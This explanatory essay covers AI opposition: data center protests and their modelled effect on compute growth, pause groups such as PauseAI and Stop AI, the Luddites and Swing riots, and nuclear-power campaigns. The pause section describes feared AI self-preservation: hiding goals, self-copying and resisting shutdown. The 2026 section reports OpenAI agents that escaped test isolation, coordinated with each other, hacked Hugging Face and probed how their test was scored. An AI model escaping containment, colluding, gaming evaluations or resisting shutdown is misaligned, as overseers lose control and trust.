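Data Center Watch's first report divided its $64 billion total into $18 billion of projects that opponents had blocked and $46 billion that they had delayed, so about 28% of the value was blocked. If that share still held in the first quarter of 2026, the $130 billion would include about $37 billion of blocked projects. But the share may have changed, and Data Center Watch's published totals don't show how many blocked projects moved elsewhere.

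Some protests have clearly slowed building. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another in the area. Within months it had approval for a large expansion in neighboring Mount Pleasant. In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a data center called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the data center city water. The developer kept the site, outside the city limits, and changed the design to cool with air. The protests kept a data center out of Caledonia and saved water in Tucson, but they did not keep a comparable amount of computing from going ahead.

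Companies also apply for more than they intend to build. A developer may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets a connection first, so a refusal in one county may not set it back. Texas could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand, which is of the same order as the power all the world's AI computing uses today, but much of that demand would probably never have materialized.

Data center construction has kept growing despite the protests. It reached a record in the first half of 2026, according to a report by the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets was vacant, so companies were filling space about as fast as builders could finish it. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But CBRE also listed local approvals, along with power and fiber-optic connections, as a constraint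 on where companies build, which suggests that protests have made building harder in some places.

Suppose that protests do reduce the total. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If protests cut those additions by some fraction and growth otherwise continues at the same rate, the industry reaches any given level later by

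9 months × log₂(1 / (1 − cut)).

A 10% cut causes a delay of 9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 1.4 months. If protests reduce the industry's additions in a quarter from 100 units to 90, ordinary growth brings them back to 100 in about six weeks. The delay is 3.7 months for a 25% cut and nine months for a 50% cut. Epoch's figure is global, so a 10% cut in the United States alone would cause a delay of less than 1.4 months.

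This calculation assumes that opposition takes the same share of capacity every quarter. If opposition keeps spreading, it could slow growth, and the delay would get longer each year. Epoch's doubling time corresponds to growth of about 2.5 times a year. If protests cut that to two times a year, additions after three years would be 8 times today's level instead of almost 16, and the industry would be about nine months behind. So a large effect depends on opposition growing faster than companies can find new places to build.

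Nothing so far shows that protests have slowed building. New capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and more slowly from 2024 on, but that slowdown began before most of the opposition existed. Epoch finds some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could arrive late. But developers also wait for transformers, grid connections and electricians, so protests don't explain every delay. Money may become a limit too, since Epoch expected the combined investment of five of the biggest technology companies to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026.

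The campaigns have had a clearer effect on the terms on which companies build. Maine has ended business tax incentives for data centers. In March 2026 South Dakota's governor signed two laws that set new requirements for large data centers, including on infrastructure costs. Such rules address the complaint about bills and could make a center more expensive without preventing it. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reported that developers had begun to fight refusals and had won some cases.

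It is also too early to see the full effect. A large data center usually takes a year or more to build after approval, and many of the chips sold in 2026 went into buildings approved before the number of opposition groups doubled. If the refusals of 2026 reduce computing capacity, the loss should begin to appear in 2027 and 2028.

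## What do the groups that want AI paused or stopped do?

Pause groups want governments to stop companies from training more powerful models anywhere. Unlike people who fight a data center to keep it out of their county, they gain little if Microsoft moves a project from one Wisconsin town to the next.

Engineers train an AI model instead of writing its rules, so they can test what it does but can't reliably tell what goal it is pursuing. These groups fear that a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to hide it, copy itself and resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal once it was off. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a worst case in which AI begins improving AI faster than people can follow, and its makers lose control of the result.

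Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. PauseAI's report on a London march (2026) included the claim that most experts see a 10% to 50% chance of extinction if companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That overstates the agreement. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer for extinction or a similar disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, though their questions did not assume that anyone builds superintelligence. These figures are all personal judgments about something that has never happened. Campaigners respond that any airliner with a 5% chance of crashing would be grounded.

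### Four groups

| Group | Demand | Methods | Breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty that pauses training of the most powerful general AI | Marches, emails to legislators, meetings | Forbidden |
| PauseAI US | The same pause | Protests, visits to congressional offices | Forbidden |
| Stop AI | A ban on artificial general intelligence | Blocking doors, interrupting events | Allowed if nonviolent |
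| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful systems, and no superintelligence | Lobbying and advertising | Doesn't arise, since it holds no demonstrations |

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023. PauseAI calls on governments "to sign an international treaty implementing a pause on the training" of the most powerful general AI systems, until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The pause would apply to new training, so today's chatbots could keep running.

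PauseAI is small and has little money. In June 2026 it told potential donors that it had spent less than $600,000 since its founding and that its money would run out in October. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund, started with well over 100 times as much. PauseAI counted more than 15 national groups and about 200 new volunteer applications a month, but a few volunteers do most of the work. The British chapter, one of the strongest, said earlier that year that about 20 people spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work and perhaps 100 would reliably turn up when asked.

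PauseAI US is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare campaigner. Because the two groups share a name, the reputation of one affects the other. Some AI safety advocates who favor slowing AI say they won't give money to either group because of Elmore's personal attacks on people who work at AI companies or attend events with them. A member of Elmore's staff replied that it is wrong to work for a company you believe may destroy humanity, and that someone should say so.

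ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, a London AI start-up. PauseAI's chief executive estimates that ControlAI's budget is roughly ten times PauseAI's. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025), ControlAI once hired a blimp to fly over an international AI summit, but its main achievement was getting members of the UK Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk. The statement asks ministers for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much easier for a politician to support than a call to stop training them.

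### Why Stop AI broke away

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them break the law in protest. Transformer calls Stop AI the most radical of the groups.

The sociologist Charles Tilly held that movements impress people in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI cites Tilly in its own plans and uses marches mainly to show numbers. It wants legislators to see a crowd of ordinary voters who will remember the issue at the next election, and arrests would undermine that impression. Stop AI has never had large numbers, so it shows commitment. Three people can get into the news by sitting down in front of OpenAI's doors, but usually not by holding signs across the street.

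Police arrested Reichstadter and two others for blocking those doors in February 2025. That November, someone from the San Francisco public defender's office walked on stage during an event and served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena for the protesters' trial. Stop AI welcomed the trial as a chance to put the danger of extinction before a jury.

Stop AI has also targeted people who share its fears. In February 2025, one of its protesters interrupted an effective altruism conference and called the chair of a trust that oversees Anthropic a murderer. In April, another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns that it could cause human extinction. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI. Stop AI expelled Kirchner in late 2025.

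### From an open letter to hunger strikes

The demand for a pause first reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading lab paused, and Musk launched a rival AI company the same year. But PauseAI took up the letter's idea two months after it was published.

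PauseAI's early protests were tiny. Two people came to the first one in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office. In May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul, the group held protests in 13 countries. These showed that it had small numbers of members in many places.

In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices, Reichstadter at Anthropic in San Francisco and two others, including the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, at Google DeepMind in London. The strikes lasted from about a week to a month. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop. Trazzi asked only that DeepMind promise to stop releasing more advanced models if the other big companies did the same.

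That conditional promise suits a company that says it races only because its rivals do. DeepMind did not make it during the strike. According to PauseAI, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said by the following February that he would support a pause in principle. Nothing links his remark to the strike, and it does not commit the company to anything, since each lab can wait for the others to go first.

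### Letters and meetings

Volunteers spend much of their time lobbying politicians. One Australian volunteer, who works in IT, took about six hours to write a first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, an aide said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although polls showed wide concern. PauseAI draws on stories like this to argue that an expert can persuade a legislator in an afternoon, but the legislator won't act until voters ask. In February 2026 Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, made the same point to PauseAI when she agreed with its position and asked for more public support.

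PauseAI's German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Elsewhere the group relies more on a web tool that lets supporters send a representative a personalized email in under a minute. In early 2026 it used the tool in 14 countries before an AI summit in India, and supporters sent thousands of emails. Legislators know these emails take little effort, so a few voters who ask for a meeting probably have more influence. Four days before the summit opened, PauseAI Global (2026) celebrated the first 1,000 signatures on a petition for the summit.

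PauseAI's most concrete campaign accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. In 2024 Google and other companies signed voluntary commitments to test their most powerful models and be open about the results. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a full safety report. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the British chapter's own account, says that 63 UK politicians signed its August 2025 open letter making the accusation. Time magazine's story on the letter reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had not received the model before its release.

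A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next big model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed, but Google could have had other reasons, such as wanting to stay on good terms with a government that buys its products. Even if the letter helped, it only got Google to keep an existing promise about testing and didn't stop Google from training the model.

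The chapter also gained allies in Parliament through the letter. In December 2025 it helped to organize a debate there on AI safety, sent a memo to every member of the House of Commons and drafted some of the speeches. It believes that three members used its notes, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed one of the chapter's amendments to a cybersecurity bill. Only two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and a few parliamentary staff had come to a film screening for politicians that October, as the chapter acknowledged when Trazzi, who made the film, asked.

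### The trigger events of 2026

The movement got two shocks in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR found in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Campaigners had warned for years that AI would escape from its test environment, as these agents did.

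The most visible response was a letter in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. They asked for the means to slow AI development, whereas PauseAI wants governments to use those means.

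The second shock came on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives." The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, backed Coxon, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and saying Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was joining OpenAI's board, warned that "most people could die." According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe.

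Little in these warnings was new. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier ones from prominent people in the industry since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. One explanation for the difference is that the public was already angry about data centers by September 2026, so people were ready to believe the worst of the companies building them. Another is that posts sometimes spread mainly because other people are spreading them, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence that Coxon is right or wrong. Some people suspected marketing because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, though a company in that position has an obvious reason not to want its staff saying its product may kill people.

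By most signs, September was a trigger event for the pause groups. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell." Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in Britain signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. Joseph Miller, the group's British director, credited Coxon. The surge came after the resignation, but news of the July hacking had also been building, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

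PauseAI had planned for such a moment. In its June appeal, it argued that a shock creates only a brief opportunity, and that only a movement with trained organizers already in place can use it. The opportunity came a few weeks before PauseAI expected to run out of money.

### The autumn marches

Most of the 2026 turnout figures come from organizers or from reporters' rough estimates.

| Event | Organizers | Turnout | Main demand |
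|---|---|---|---|
| London, February | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | 300 (PauseAI) or 500 (Pull the Plug) | Company chiefs should back a pause |
| London, mid-September | PauseAI | No published count | No next generation of AI |
| London, November 21 | PauseAI | "Hundreds" or about 1,000 | A moratorium on advanced AI until it is shown to be safe |
| London, December 5 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds | Democratic control and regulation of AI, and limits on data centers |
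| Stockholm, December 5 | PauseAI Sweden | Several hundred | A pause on the most advanced systems |

The September protest took place at the gates of Downing Street, the prime minister's official residence. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the protest to Hubinger's warning. The same week, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that the government should "heed the warnings" of the people developing AI. She said it was ready to work with other countries on safety but did not promise a pause.

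The November 21 rally came a week after marches in several cities. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported that hundreds of people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, with placards such as "The dumbest way to die." Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives a higher figure and says PauseAI called the rally its largest so far. Both figures could be right, since people come and go during a march and "hundreds" can mean 900.

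The British chapter's protests were already growing before September. The chapter had noticed that they were roughly doubling in size every seven months, though it warned against taking the number seriously. At that pace, the 300 marchers of February would have become a little over 700 by late November without any trigger event. September brought the biggest burst of publicity in the group's history, which added a few hundred marchers if the November turnout was really 1,000, but had no visible effect if it was 700.

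Signing up for a campaign takes little effort, like answering a poll. Even if only 20,000 people signed up in September and every marcher in November was one of them, 19 out of 20 did not march. Many of them presumably live far from London. The chapter has said it hopes to bring a million people to Westminster after a serious AI accident. If marches doubled in size every seven months, a march of 300 would grow to a million in almost seven years. PauseAI thinks the world has much less time than that, so the plan depends on an accident that is frightening but survivable.

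The protests outside Britain were smaller still, except for one in Stockholm. Several hundred people gathered in a square there on December 5, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026). About as many marched in February in London, a much larger city.

One of the main objections to PauseAI's strategy concerns where the group operates. Companies in the United States and China build the most advanced models, but PauseAI has no chapter in China, and its US namesake is a separate organization. One reader of its June appeal, who liked the strategy, said this was the main reason they had not donated. An Australian volunteer answered that allies and trading partners have some influence over both powers, and that neither would see a proposal from a middle-sized country as a trick by its rival. Past treaties offer some support for that, but none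 of them required the two richest countries to give up a technology they were racing to build.

### Who marches together

The march in London on December 5 brought together people who had rarely campaigned on the same side. The climate group Extinction Rebellion organized it with Pull the Plug, a British group concerned mainly with the harm AI already does. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered supporters a choice of blocs, including climate, trade union, anti-racist and student ones, and listed grievances including copyright theft, surveillance and the spread of data centers. Human extinction was not on the list, although one placard at the march read "Stop AI before it stops us."

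Pull the Plug had also organized the February march with PauseAI, in about equal numbers. It went past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The organizers agreed beforehand to make a pause the official demand. PauseAI later told donors that, at a discussion after the march, people who had come about present-day harms converged on the pause "of their own accord." A participant who otherwise supports PauseAI disputed this, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, that extinction made the lists because some of those present already believed in it, and that nobody seemed to change their mind. The participant also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction.

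PauseAI wants allies but doesn't want to become a general anti-AI group, and it lists a reputation for hating technology among the dangers to its plans. Its second international campaign in 2026 used fear of job loss to draw people into the subject. In France, the campaign brought in six partner organizations and held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints. When someone raises data centers, volunteers there try to stick to the facts and steer the conversation back.

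Local opponents of data centers rallied in 42 American states in July without PauseAI's help, and most of them want less noise or lower utility bills. Unions have moved closer to the pause groups, as the warning from the head of the American Federation of Teachers showed, but they bargain with employers, and a treaty on training models would not give them a contract.

The two groups that shared the February march differ most sharply. PauseAI wants a particular outcome, a pause. Pull The Plug, which describes itself on its *About Us* page as neither against technology nor anti-AI, asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen to represent the public hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI. Such an assembly might vote for a pause, or it might equally vote for stricter privacy rules and cheaper electricity and let training continue. Extinction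 Rebellion could win every limit it wants on British data centers without stopping companies from training their next models elsewhere, such as in Texas.

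## What happened to the Luddites and other machine breakers?

"Luddite" is the usual insult for people who seem to hate technology, and PauseAI worries about seeming that way. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Most of them did not oppose machinery in general. The machine they are best known for breaking, the stocking frame, had existed for about two hundred years, and the men who broke it earned their living by knitting on it.

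### What the Luddites wanted

In Nottinghamshire and the surrounding counties, knitters worked in homes and small village workshops, usually on frames rented from the merchants who sold the stockings. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes two complaints the knitters had about the merchants. The merchants used extra-wide frames to knit sheets of fabric, which they cut and sewed into cheap stockings that gave the trade a bad name. They also hired "colts," workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

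According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the knitters' campaign began in February 1811, when men in the village of Arnold removed wires that the frames needed to work and left them in local churches, to be returned if employers behaved better. On March 11, after magistrates broke up a protest in Nottingham's marketplace, some of the crowd went to Arnold and smashed about 60 frames. In November, a group stormed a merchant's house in Bulwell, where one of them was shot dead, and destroyed every wide frame but left the standard ones alone. Later raiders also broke some standard frames whose owners paid reduced rates or had put women to work on them, so the campaign protected skilled men partly at the expense of cheaper workers.

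Luddism spread north in early 1812, and the grievances changed with the machines.

| Region | Workers | Machines | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire, Leicestershire | Framework knitters | Wide stocking frames | Low rates, shoddy goods, untrained workers |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | Croppers, who trimmed woolen cloth with shears weighing 40 to 50 pounds | Shearing frames and gig mills | Machines that did the croppers' own job |
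| Lancashire and Cheshire | Mainly cotton weavers | Steam-powered looms in factories | Falling wages and high food prices |

The popular picture of the Luddites fits the croppers best, since they did want the shearing frames gone. But Binfield thinks that famine prices and the wartime loss of export markets hurt all these workers more than machines did, and that machines were the easiest target.

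Many had tried other methods first. Griffin describes a petition from textile workers that supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures but failed. Weavers won a 20% raise by striking, but wages fell again when trade slumped in late 1810. Gravener Henson, a knitters' leader who favored legal methods, got Parliament to consider a bill against the worst abuses in the trade, according to EBSCO. The House of Lords rejected it, according to The Victorian Web. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, said that legislators should "leave everything to find its own level."

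### "Collective bargaining by riot"

The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) explained in *The machine breakers* why workers would break machines they didn't hate. Knitters scattered across dozens of villages could hardly picket one another, and they had no strike fund. If one man stopped work, a hungry neighbor might take the order. Breaking the frames kept anyone from filling it and immediately cost the owner money. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot."

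Machine breaking had often worked before the Luddites. After weavers in western England broke looms in 1726 and 1727, Parliament approved an agreement that gave them largely what they wanted. Northumberland miners burned pit machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable raise. Workers who did object to a new machine could be selective. Lancashire rioters of 1778 to 1780 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

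Hobsbawm's phrase fits some places better than others. Griffin accepts the historian Matthew Roberts's finding that village knitters, unlike those in Nottingham itself, made little use of union methods or the law.

### Troops, spies and hangings

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal in 1808. In March 1812, Parliament raised the maximum penalty for breaking frames from 14 years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, blaming the violence on "circumstances of the most unparalleled distress," as quoted in Infostory's *Lord Byron and the Luddites* (2013). In the Commons, according to Hansard, the official record of debates, a member named Hutchinson doubted that the law would stop the attacks,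 and at first it didn't.

In April 1812 about 150 men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire. Cartwright and a few soldiers held them off, and two attackers died. Later that month Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, three for the murder and 14 for the mill attack and related crimes. Authorities in Lancashire and Cheshire had already hanged about ten people for mill attacks, food riots and robberies. In 1816 Luddites destroyed 53 frames at a factory in Loughborough, and six more men were hanged for it.

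Magistrates also used spies. Samuel Whitbread, a member of Parliament, said that ten men at one Luddite meeting near Manchester were spies and had urged the others on, according to the Victorian Web. Hobsbawm writes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, which suggests wide sympathy. Fear probably kept people quiet too. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a note from December 1811 that threatens informers with death.

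### Why they lost

Few of these workers could vote. In 1778 the knitters' association helped elect a sympathetic member of Parliament for Nottingham, but a bill to regulate their wages still failed. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made unions illegal. When the knitters formed a trade society to press their demands, the authorities treated it as unlawful and it collapsed.

The government was also at war, with much of the army abroad, and a parliamentary committee reported that some of the rioters had revolutionary aims. According to the Victorian Web, there is no evidence of this, though Griffin finds that radical politics were part of the Lancashire protests. Hobsbawm puts more weight on a longer-term change in the state's attitude. In the 1720s, ministers urged western weavers and their employers to settle, but by 1812 the state treated an employer's freedom to run a business as a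 matter of principle. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) likewise places Luddism at the point when the government abandoned the old laws protecting trades and imposed free markets on workers who did not want them. The workers were using a familiar tactic, but the government was no longer open to their demands.

Force helped end the movement, but Binfield also credits cheaper food, some concessions on wages and machines, and the end in June 1812 of the wartime orders that had closed export markets.

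### Captain Swing and the threshing machines

Farm laborers in southern and eastern England had more success against machines in 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, was their main winter work and could provide half of a laborer's winter income. They did it by hand with a flail, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

On August 24, a gang in the Elham Valley in Kent broke a threshing machine after warning local farmers to stop using such machines. The magistrates jailed the gang's members for only four days, though they could have had them transported for seven years. Laborers elsewhere took this as approval, and the attacks spread along with demands for higher wages and more generous poor relief. Threatening letters were signed "Swing." Griffin cites 1,976 criminal cases in total, which led to 644 prison sentences, 19 executions and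 the transportation of 505 people to what is now Tasmania.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They used advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and farming surveys to find where the machines were, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

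That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. The economists therefore compared parishes by soil type, which farmers had not chosen. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and it was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so parishes with lighter soil had more machines. Soil type had no clear relationship with unrest before 1830, but that year the parishes with lighter soil had far more riots. The result could still mislead if wheat parishes differed in some other way that mattered only in 1830, such as how badly the poor harvest hit them.

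The study's evidence that machines caused riots is stronger than its estimate of how many each one caused. The soil comparison suggests about 6.4 extra riots for every recorded machine. With about 600 machines on record, that would mean more than 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The link between machines and riots was about two-thirds weaker in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a laborer who lost threshing work could more easily find another job. The economists call that result tentative.

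Griffin notes that in many places laborers had lived with threshing machines for decades before attacking them. The two accounts are compatible, because laborers might tolerate losing winter work to a machine in a good year but not when there was no other work and bread was expensive.

### Did the riots slow the machines?

In many districts, threshing machines did not come back into general use until the 1840s. Hobsbawm thought the farm laborers, the most helpless of the machine breakers, had been the most effective. A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas where people rioted. That finding deserves less confidence because the published article omits it.

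The laborers succeeded partly because many farmers didn't care much for the machines. Some farmers left them outside for the crowd to break, and some magistrates advised farmers to give them up, until the home secretary told the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued that threshing by machine hardly paid. Yorkshire mill owners with fortunes invested in machinery had much more reason to resist.

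Delaying machines in one town could also hurt its workers if rival towns used them. Fear of the Norwich weavers supposedly kept new machines out of their city. By 1816, most cloth workers in Essex and East Anglia, the region around Norwich, had lost their jobs to competition from Yorkshire, which used more machines.

The riots may have had more influence on politics. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that English constituencies with more Swing riots nearby elected more supporters of electoral reform in 1831. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. Even if the riots helped pass the act, it gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most farm laborers did not get it until 1884.

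### Were the losers right?

Workers won legal protections slowly. Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, restricted unions again in 1825 after a wave of strikes, and gave them full legal recognition only in 1871, according to Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*. In 1834 a court sentenced six farm laborers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation for swearing a secret oath, though their union was legal. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills and created inspectors to enforce the rule. Campaigns after the Luddites won these laws, though Binfield agrees with Thompson that Luddism was an important step toward British unions.

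Wages took a long time to catch up with output. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) rose only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, real wages more than doubled and grew faster than output. Other historians dispute the timing. Charles Feinstein found little improvement for working-class families before the 1850s, while Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. But they also found little gain before 1820, so even the more optimistic estimates show little improvement during the Luddite years.

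Averages also hide what happened to people whose trades disappeared. Of 3,378 shearmen in Yorkshire in 1817, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work, according to one count. A handloom weaver in Bolton who had earned six shillings a day in 1792 could expect less than six shillings a week by 1826. Power looms were only part of the cause, since too many people had crowded into weaving before the looms were common. A shearman who was 30 in 1812 would have been 58 by 1840, when wages in Allen's data began to rise quickly.

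Thompson wanted to rescue such people from "the enormous condescension of posterity." He conceded that their hostility to industry may have been backward-looking and their plots foolhardy, but he thought that "their aspirations were valid in terms of their own experience" and that later gains could not settle whether they had acted sensibly. Croppers who predicted that the shearing frame would ruin them were usually right, and any higher wages their grandchildren earned came too late to help them.

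The strongest objection to the machine breakers' demands is that cheaper cloth helped the poor families who bought it, and that later generations would have been poorer if every threatened trade had been able to veto its machine. This objection is stronger against the croppers, who wanted a machine gone, than against the knitters, whose demands for fair rates and trained workers would have left most frames running. The gains from machines could also have funded compensation for workers. West Coast dock employers paid such compensation in 1960, but Parliament in 1812 was unwilling even to regulate the stocking trade.

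### Who uses the name now

In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes toward a "Neo-Luddite manifesto," according to The Anarchist Library's *The Neo-Luddites*. More recently, teenagers in Brooklyn founded a Luddite Club for people who put away their smartphones. The journalist Brian Merchant's 2023 book *Blood in the Machine* presented the Luddites as forerunners of workers who resist big technology companies. Binfield objects to borrowing the name and to using it as an insult, because both ignore the particular conditions of the Luddites' time.

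The parallel with the Luddites fits artists and writers best. The knitters complained about shoddy stockings, much as critics now complain about AI "slop." Like the knitters, the screenwriters of 2023 mostly wanted to set terms for how a machine was used. Governments resisting workers' demands have also cited foreign rivals, France in 1812 and China today.

But today's critics can vote, join legal unions, sue and put a data center to a public vote. Breaking machines would also achieve less, because a company can keep copies of an AI model in several places. The comparison with the Luddites is weakest for the pause groups, which think AI could kill everyone, including its owners. The merchants who rented out wide frames correctly expected to profit from them.

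## How did campaigns against nuclear power and genetic engineering end?

Unlike the Luddites of 1812, opponents of nuclear reactors and genetically modified (GM) crops could vote, sue and found political parties, and they won a good deal. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and European farmers grow almost no GM crops. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic experiments for seven months in 1976 and 1977, then let them go ahead under its own safety rules. Like the AI pause groups, most of these campaigners feared harms that hadn't happened yet, whereas the Luddites could already see their wages falling.

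### Nuclear power, from Wyhl to Fukushima

In 1973 the government of Baden-Württemberg, a state in southwestern Germany, picked the village of Wyhl for a nuclear plant. Winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would shade their vines. Others feared radiation, and many distrusted a state that would license the plant while owning much of the utility that wanted to build it. Builders arrived on February 17, 1975, and local people occupied the site the next day. Police cleared them with water cannons, but about 28,000 people came to the site that weekend, and some of them stayed for eight months. A court withdrew the plant's license in 1977 and a higher court restored it in 1982, but the plant was never built.

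The movement's first big trigger event came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear effect on people's health. But that month the West German government was seeking approval for a nuclear waste plant at Gorleben, in Lower Saxony. More than 50,000 people then demonstrated, and the state's prime minister, Ernst Albrecht, said the project could not proceed against such opposition, according to Cornell scholar Dorothy Nelkin in Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*.

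An accident has this effect only where people are ready to use it. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries before and after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Protest rose sharply in Germany, rose modestly in Switzerland and hardly changed in France or the Netherlands, although in the first weeks nobody could say reliably which country the fallout had hit hardest. Germans were already fighting a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the explosion. The Social Democrats, one of the two biggest parties, had opposed the plant since 1984. The Dutch government, which faced an election, quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, and a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed.

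The German movement also produced a political ally, the Green party. In 1998 the Greens entered the national government with the Social Democrats, and the two parties banned new reactors and negotiated a slow phase-out of the old ones. Angela Merkel's center-right government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. A few months later, on March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. An estimated 250,000 Germans protested in the following days and weeks, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). Merkel suspended the extension almost at once and took eight older reactors offline. Two weeks after the accident, voters in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, gave the Greens enough seats to lead a state government for the first time. By the end of May, Merkel's government had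 decided to close every reactor by 2022.

### Why did France keep building?

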